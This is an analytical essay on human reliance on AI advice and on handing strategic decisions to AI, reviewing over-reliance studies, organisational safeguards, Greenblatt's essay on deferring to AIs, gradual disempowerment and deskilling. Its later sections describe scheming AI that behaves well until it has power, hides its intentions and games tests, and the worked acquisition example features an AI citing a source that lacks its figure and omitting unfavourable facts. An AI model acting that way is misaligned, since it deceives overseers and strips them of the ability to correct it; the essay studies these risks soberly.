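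Participants used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Participants said they relied on the documents more often than on anything else. But every group had the documents, so the study cannot show how much the documents reduced over-reliance.

Explanations did reduce how much people read. In the group without them, 83 per cent of participants opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the other two groups. The layout probably encouraged reading, since the documents were on the same screen as the verdict. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, participants who were given links to outside sources clicked on any of them only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. Some participants also trusted documents more because they contained statistics, although the researchers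 had removed the names of the sources.

An experiment with doctors suggests that reading the evidence behind AI advice does not fully protect against over-reliance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with citations. The physicians also judged whether each citation supported the answer. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. The table covers the cases in which the physician's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both.

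| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted the AI's right answer | Kept own right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI | 93 of 121 (77 per cent) | 8 of 23 (35 per cent) |
| None supported the AI | 17 of 50 (34 per cent) | 23 of 25 (92 per cent) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, about two-thirds of the physicians who had been right gave up their answer. The researchers did not randomly assign convincing citations to answers, so harder questions may explain part of this result. There were also few wrong answers.

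The study's figures do not show that the physicians should have trusted the AI less. The physicians chose correctly in 141 of these 219 disagreements. Accepting the AI's answer only when a citation supported it would have been right 146 times, and always accepting it would have been right 171 times. The AI was better than the physicians at these questions, so rejecting its unsupported answers would have meant losing 50 right answers to avoid 25 wrong ones.

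A company seldom knows that its AI adviser is much better than its staff. Unless it does, anyone who checks a citation should also look for evidence against the answer, because a real source can support a wrong conclusion.

### Saying "I'm not sure", or nothing

An AI could tell users when to doubt it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which first-person wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance when people looked up information. Raees and Papangelis report that showing users an AI's uncertainty had no effect, but they cite only one study.

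In the fact-checking study, participants used the AI's verdict 63 per cent of the time when its certainty score was high and 47 per cent when it was low. The researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often in both cases, so the score was no guide to accuracy.

Expressed uncertainty helps only if the AI is more likely to express it when its answer is wrong. Suppose 80 of an AI's 100 answers are right, and it expresses doubt about 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 16 of the 80 right ones. A user who checks only the 32 doubtful answers will check 16 of the 20 errors. If the AI expressed doubt about 32 answers at random, the user would check only six or seven errors.

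Some developers go further and have the AI give no answer when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call *abstention*. Wolczynski and colleagues tested how this affects people's use of the advice they do receive. They analysed data from 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, answering each time before seeing any AI advice. One group received advice every time. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and twice saw the message "No advice available."

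The researchers then compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions. People who rated their own financial skill highly switched 38 per cent of the time with constant advice and 53 per cent with abstention. For everyone else, the figures were 73 and 68 per cent, a difference that chance could explain.

Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts interested. When their first answers were wrong, those who always received advice accepted less of it as the experiment went on, although the advice was always sound. They also reported more mental effort than those whose AI sometimes abstained. But the researchers attribute only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance to reduced effort, so most of the increase remains unexplained.

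The experiment cannot show whether abstention reduces over-reliance, because the AI never gave wrong advice and abstained at random. If a real system abstained on the wrong questions, confident users might accept more of its remaining errors. A company would need to compare the system's accuracy on the questions it answers with its accuracy on those it would have skipped.

### AI as a dissenter

Human devil's advocates have a mixed record, partly because people argue half-heartedly for views they do not hold. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) suggests that AI might do better. It describes an experiment from *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model challenged the conclusions of groups making risk predictions. The groups examined the information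 more carefully, and their decisions could improve "under the right conditions".

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) studied groups in which some members had more power than others. One junior participant felt less isolated when an AI raised objections, saying "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought the effort was not worthwhile if the group would decide the same thing anyway. These individual reactions do not show that the decisions improved.

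*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared two ways of using AI to help group members who disagree with a powerful majority. When the AI raised its own objections, the discussion became broader and the atmosphere improved. When it rephrased a dissenter's message to hide who sent it, participants often felt less safe and less satisfied. A manager who wants to hear from junior staff may therefore do better to have the AI raise its own objections than to have it pass on theirs anonymously.

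An AI can argue as fluently against a sound plan as against a bad one. To judge whether its objections help, researchers would need to count how many right decisions a group abandons after hearing them, as well as how many wrong decisions the group corrects.

A panel of different models is another source of dissent. Second opinions improved reliance in two studies that Raees and Papangelis cite. Models often make the same mistakes, so a panel is most useful for identifying claims on which they disagree, which staff can check first.

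### Measures for organisations

None of the experiments above tested the measures that organisations can build into their routines. Four of them have a reasonable case behind them.

The first safeguard is to log which judgements came from AI, along with the prompts, as a professor at the National Intelligence University recommends for intelligence agencies. A log helps people trace an error, though it does not prevent one. Nobody had told the chief constable of West Midlands Police that his force was using Copilot, so he told MPs that it did not use AI. Logs take little time to keep, though they can become evidence in a lawsuit.

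Organisations can also decide which AI recommendations to check by how much is at stake and how easily the decision can be reversed. Suppose a check costs £500 of staff time, 10 per cent of an AI's recommendations are wrong, and the check catches half of those. If a wrong decision costs £1,000, checking saves an average of £50, which is less than the check costs. If a wrong decision costs £500,000, checking saves £25,000 before the cost of the check. But if staff also reject one good recommendation in 20, and each of those mistakes costs £500,000 too, that saving falls to £2,500. Checks on important decisions are worth much more if the people doing them know the subject.

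Naming a person who must answer for each decision gives that person a reason to check it. Deloitte's clients found that a firm's acceptance of responsibility is worth little if nobody has read the sources. The named person should therefore have to explain the main argument and the best objection to it without the AI's help. Otherwise, they may approve the decision without checking it.

Finally, an organisation can compare the AI's past advice with what happened. Of the four safeguards, only this one can show whether people should rely on the AI more or less. It works well for advice that is given often and can be checked soon, such as sales forecasts, and badly for advice on mergers.

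### An acquisition, step by step

Suppose a firm is considering buying a competitor for £40 million. The finance director expects the competitor to be worth £60 million to the firm if the merger goes well and £20 million if it goes badly, so the deal breaks even at a 50 per cent chance of success. An AI adviser recommends buying and puts the chance at 80 per cent, which would make the competitor worth £52 million on average.

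The decision is expensive and hard to reverse, so the firm uses every safeguard and makes the finance director answerable for the recommendation. Before anyone on the board sees the AI's advice, three directors separately write down their estimates of the chance of success: 40, 45 and 50 per cent. At the average of 45 per cent, the competitor is worth £38 million, which is less than the price.

If each director then moved halfway towards the AI's figure, their average would rise to 62.5 per cent and the competitor would look worth £45 million, so they would buy it instead of refusing. Because the first estimates are written down, the finance director can ask each director what they learned that justified the change.

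Staff find in the log that a manager originally asked, "Why would buying this competitor strengthen our position?" They start a new conversation and ask the AI to compare buying, forming a partnership and doing nothing, without hinting at a preference. This time it rates a partnership as highly as a purchase, which shows that the original question had biased the advice.

Next, an analyst opens the sources the AI cited. The AI's case for the deal depends on the competitor keeping 95 per cent of its customers each year, and the AI cites an industry report for that figure. The report exists but doesn't contain the figure, and the competitor's own records show a rate of 80 per cent. The analyst also searches for evidence against the deal, because the AI may have left it out even if its citations are accurate.

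The firm then asks for objections from a second AI model and from the manager who would have to combine the two companies. The manager points out that the savings the AI had mentioned depend on the competitor's engineers, and that half of their contracts end within a year, which the AI had left out.

Finally, the finance director checks the AI's record. It gave an 80 per cent chance to 50 earlier events involving contract renewals and sales, but only 30 happened. A well-calibrated adviser would do that badly less than once in 1,000 such tests, so the AI is almost certainly overconfident about events of that kind. Those forecasts are a weak guide to mergers, though. The director also finds that only 40 of 100 comparable acquisitions paid off. The table shows which problems each step could catch.

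| Step | Invented fact | Biased framing | Overconfident forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors record their own estimates first | No | Partly, by exposing a change of mind | Partly, by exposing the gap |
| Staff log the question and ask a neutral one | No | Yes, if the question caused it | No |
| An analyst opens the sources and looks for contrary evidence | Yes | Partly, by finding omissions | Only if it rests on a false fact |
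| A manager and a second model object | Sometimes | Yes, if they know what is missing | Sometimes |
| The finance director checks past forecasts and similar deals | No | No | Yes |

The directors now write down new estimates and vote on another day, when the effect of a persuasive conversation may have faded. If their average is still 45 per cent, the firm should offer less than £38 million or refuse the deal. But if the AI's estimate of 80 per cent was right, refusing would cost the firm £12 million on average.

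None of these steps would reveal that the competitor had falsified its customer records, because the analyst, the directors and both models would be relying on the same false documents. They would also not reveal a rival's secret plan to launch a product that makes the competitor's obsolete. And they would do little to stop a chief executive who had already decided to buy, since he could keep rewording the question until he liked the answer and ignore the log.

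## Should strategic decisions ever be handed to AI altogether?

The case for letting AI decide alone is strongest when people can measure its accuracy and can take the decision back if it does badly. Most strategic decisions don't meet the first condition, and many don't meet the second. Some AI safety researchers nevertheless expect competition to push companies and governments to hand over more decisions over time. Others warn that people could end up with little influence even if each decision to delegate is sensible. Weak evidence suggests that doctors lose skill after working with AI, but it comes from spotting growths during examinations, which is very different from judging strategy.

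### When approval stops being a decision

Handing a decision to an AI means letting its choice take effect without weighing it first. This can happen even if a person still approves every choice. If an AI sends a manager 400 price changes a day, a manager who does nothing else for eight hours has 72 seconds for each. The manager will probably approve most of them unread, so in practice the AI sets the prices.

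Refusing to hand over decisions also does harm if the AI is better at them. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, the manager who ignored the AI got 70 right and the one who always deferred got 80. If the decisions were about which bridges to repair first, ten extra mistakes could kill people.

Human advisers also make mistakes and have interests of their own. A bank that advises on a takeover may earn its largest fee only if the deal goes through, and a department head may oppose a closure to save their own job. The fair comparison is therefore between the AI and the people who would otherwise decide.

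### Greenblatt's case for deferring

The most developed argument for handing over strategy to AI concerns AI companies. It comes from *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt uses "deferring" to mean having AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and making strategic decisions.

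Greenblatt argues that as AI becomes more capable, avoiding deference becomes uncompetitive and then infeasible for more and more decisions. Beyond some level of capability, people could not restrain a system that turned against them. He therefore concentrates on how to make deference safer. He thinks full deference is probably the best strategy for developers who have run out of time, but he does not argue for that view in the essay. He also writes that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and that more time would be much better.

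For deference to go well, he wants the AI systems to:

- avoid *scheming*, or secretly working against the people in charge;
- pursue those people's interests even on work that nobody can check;
- have roughly the judgement of top human experts, including on questions that offer little or no feedback;
- let a chosen group of humans correct them or shut them down;
- keep these qualities through the equivalent of years of work with little human help.

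Most of the essay assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming. This is a large assumption, because Greenblatt thinks ruling out scheming is most of the difficulty in becoming confident that deference is safe.

He would defer to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because he expects more capable ones to be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. The first systems would not have to be perfect, since they would work on making later ones more trustworthy. If they start out good enough, he guesses they have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks. But he is very uncertain how anyone would estimate the chance of deference going well, so the figure deserves little weight.

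Greenblatt also considers a partial handover. If AI were safe to rely on for everything except strategy, humans could make the strategic choices until later systems were ready. However, he doubts that keeping only the highest-level decisions would make the requirements for safe deference much easier to meet. One likely reason is that a leader who chooses among options the AI drew up, using its forecasts, depends on it almost as much as one who lets it choose.

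### Can anyone verify that the AI decides better?

AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make their systems good at short tasks whose results customers can check. Greenblatt expects them to succeed at this, which leaves the tasks that are hard to check, including high-level strategy. Testers cannot simply mark the answers to such tasks, so they have to test the system on other work and hope that its performance carries over. Some tests are also too dangerous to run even once, such as letting an AI manage a real nuclear crisis to see how well it does.

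Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a year for a company. It gets 95 per cent of the 900 routine ones right, but only half of the 100 strategic ones. The company can check only the routine decisions, so it would see a score of 95 per cent whether the AI was excellent at strategy or no better than chance.

Critics object that training has the same weakness, for much the same reason that it produces sycophancy. If a shipping line's directors wrongly believe demand will keep rising and reward the plans they find most convincing, their AI adviser is unlikely to learn to warn them that demand will fall.

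Some supporters of deference, who call it "passing the buck" to AI, propose moving in small steps. People would first check an AI on tasks that take a month, then rely on it to check a successor on tasks that take two months, and so on. Each new task would differ only a little from the last, so a system that had behaved well would probably continue to do so. These supporters don't require perfect safety. They would defer to the AI once it was as capable and trustworthy as the people it replaced, since human overseers also make mistakes and leak secrets.

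Going from one month to 128 months, or nearly 11 years, takes seven doublings. If each doubling has a 95 per cent chance of preserving the AI's good judgement, the chance that all seven do is about 70 per cent. Supporters reply that errors need not build up, because each generation of AI could find and repair the faults in the next. But each generation would have to recognise those faults, and the critics' objection applies to its judgement too.

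A scheming AI might also behave well at every step until it had enough power to stop pretending. If developers caught it and trained it to behave, it might just learn to hide its intentions better. Developers could instead keep some tests out of training and use them only to choose between models, which would make those tests harder to game.

An honest system could also fail. A kind and truthful surgeon put in charge of a central bank might do great damage without deceiving anyone. Good conduct on familiar tasks is evidence about an AI's honesty, but much weaker evidence about its competence at new ones.

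The main weakness in the case for handing strategy over to AI is that decisions about acquisitions and wars, unlike sales forecasts, do not quickly produce enough results to show how good the AI is.

### Losing influence one delegation at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it and nobody chose to give it up. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Both also need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, which gives even unelected rulers a reason to keep people fairly content. If AI did most of that work, rulers and companies would have less reason to care what people wanted.

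Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to behave like states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them. The problems would also reinforce one another, because companies that grew rich by replacing workers could use their wealth to influence the laws on doing so.

The same thing could happen inside one company. Suppose it hands pricing to AI in January, purchasing in March and hiring in June, and each change saves money. By December, a manager who wants to take purchasing back from the AI must plan around prices and staffing set by other systems, and the people who used to do the work may have left. Each delegation made the earlier ones harder to reverse, but nobody considered that when approving it.

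Companies may also stop training people for work they expect AI to take over. Kulveit and colleagues call this *anticipatory disinvestment*. A company that does this could become dependent on AI partly because it expected to.

The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which describes itself as rough notes, makes three main replies:

- If AI reliably pursues human interests, letting it decide could be very good for people, and refusing could be a "grave mistake".
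- Some people would still own the companies and machines and receive the income, so the likelier danger is that a few people end up with most of the power.
- A gradual process gives people time to understand the problem and respond, perhaps with AI's help.

The first reply is right if people know the AI is trustworthy, but it doesn't explain how they could know that. The second weakens the claim that all humans would lose influence, but even if it is right, most people still would. The third depends on people noticing the problem while they can still reverse it.

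The essay also considers how people might fail to notice. They might prefer AI that flatters them, and companies might stop selling systems that give unwelcome warnings. The author found this story more convincing than expected, but their personal guess is that all humans losing power while AI remains technically under control is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

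*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that predictions of gradual disempowerment also assume that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled before AI could do most work, companies and governments would still need people.

### Can people still do the work they handed over?

An organisation can take a decision back from AI only if it has someone who can still make it well. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes *deskilling* as the loss of a skill through lack of practice. In theory, people can lose a skill this way even if each decision to delegate is reasonable, but there is little evidence from working professionals.

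Much of the discussion concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found only one study that directly measured skill loss. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined the work of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection system with those done without AI in the three months after.

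| Period | Examinations without AI | Examinations that found an adenoma | Detection rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4 |
| After AI arrived | 648 | 145 | 22.4 |

The rate at which the doctors found adenomas fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later examinations.

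Chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall, but other changes might. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become much less skilled. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that exposure to AI "substantially reduced" the doctors' ability, but a before-and-after comparison cannot establish that.

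Training with AI might even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later examinations, but the study included only six doctors. The introduction to a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, notes that there is still little evidence on whether these systems improve or weaken doctors' skills over time.

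*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a better measure of skill loss, which compares the decisions people make unaided after a period of using AI to those they would have made if they had never used it. Suppose loan officers get 80 per cent of unaided decisions right before using AI and 76 per cent a year later. If similar officers who never had AI fell to 77 per cent because the economy had changed, the estimated effect of using AI is a loss of 1 percentage point, not 4.

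Other experiments suggest that how people use AI matters. *Brainrot* describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice programmers, in which those with AI understood the code less well, especially if they used it passively. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it. Weaker solvers may have asked for more help, so the AI may not have caused all of that difference.

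*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback meant to make people think about how they were using AI. Participants who received it later scored about as well without AI as people who had never had AI help. The feedback therefore seems to have prevented a loss of skill, but it did not produce a gain.

None of these studies tested strategic judgement. The theory could apply to it, because a director who never works through an acquisition gets no practice at it. But directors already get so little practice and feedback that they may have less skill to lose than a doctor who performs hundreds of examinations. *AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as easy to detect because people's assessed performance gets worse. That is true of colonoscopy, but companies have no similar assessment for strategy. The Polish researchers needed 1,443 examinations to find a 6-point fall, which is more than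 the number of acquisitions any board will make.

Losing a skill does little harm if the AI is always available and better than the person who used to do the job. It matters more if the supplier withdraws the system, or if the person's remaining job is to notice its mistakes. Organisations can limit the risk by having staff make some decisions unaided, although staff may make more mistakes that way.

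A board can take back an AI's authority to choose acquisitions, but it can't easily separate two companies that have already merged. If the AI's choices are hard to undo, the board needs to know that the AI's judgement is good before handing over those decisions.

### Will rivals wait?

Greenblatt agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that competition will push organisations to hand decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to fall behind those that do not, perhaps until they can no longer compete.

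Two rivals can both end up worse off this way. Suppose two retailers must each choose whether to keep human review of their AI's pricing. Review slows them down, but without it their systems may start a price war. The table shows one retailer's yearly profit in millions of pounds, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps review | 10 | 6 |
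| Drops review | 13 | 8 |

The retailer earns more that year by dropping review, whatever the rival does. But if both drop it, each earns £8 million instead of £10 million.

The result can change if the retailers compete every year. A retailer that drops review first gains £3 million. If its rival then drops review too, the first retailer earns £2 million a year less than if both had kept it, so after two more years it has lost more than it gained. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* predicts that AI companies and leading states will face this kind of repeated choice, and suggests that their small number will help them cooperate. But each side must be able to see whether the other still reviews its AI's decisions, which is hard from outside. An agreement between retailers about pricing could also break competition law, so a rule from a regulator might work better.

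States have no regulator above them. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors asked whether local governments in an arms race could end the race if each had its own highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a deal that humans had missed. They might also race to make binding threats, or reject a deal for fear of losing power later. The co-author was not certain that AI representatives would fail, though the paper's argument partly depends on it.

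The pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI is often weaker than these arguments imply. A trading firm that waits an hour for human approval may lose the trade. But if an acquisition takes nine months, ten days of review by the directors lengthens it by only about 4 per cent. A company can usually accept that delay even if its rivals don't wait.

A company can also fall behind if its directors use those ten days to overrule an AI that judges acquisitions better than they do. It will then make worse acquisitions than a rival that deferred, and neither company may ever find out which of them chose better.
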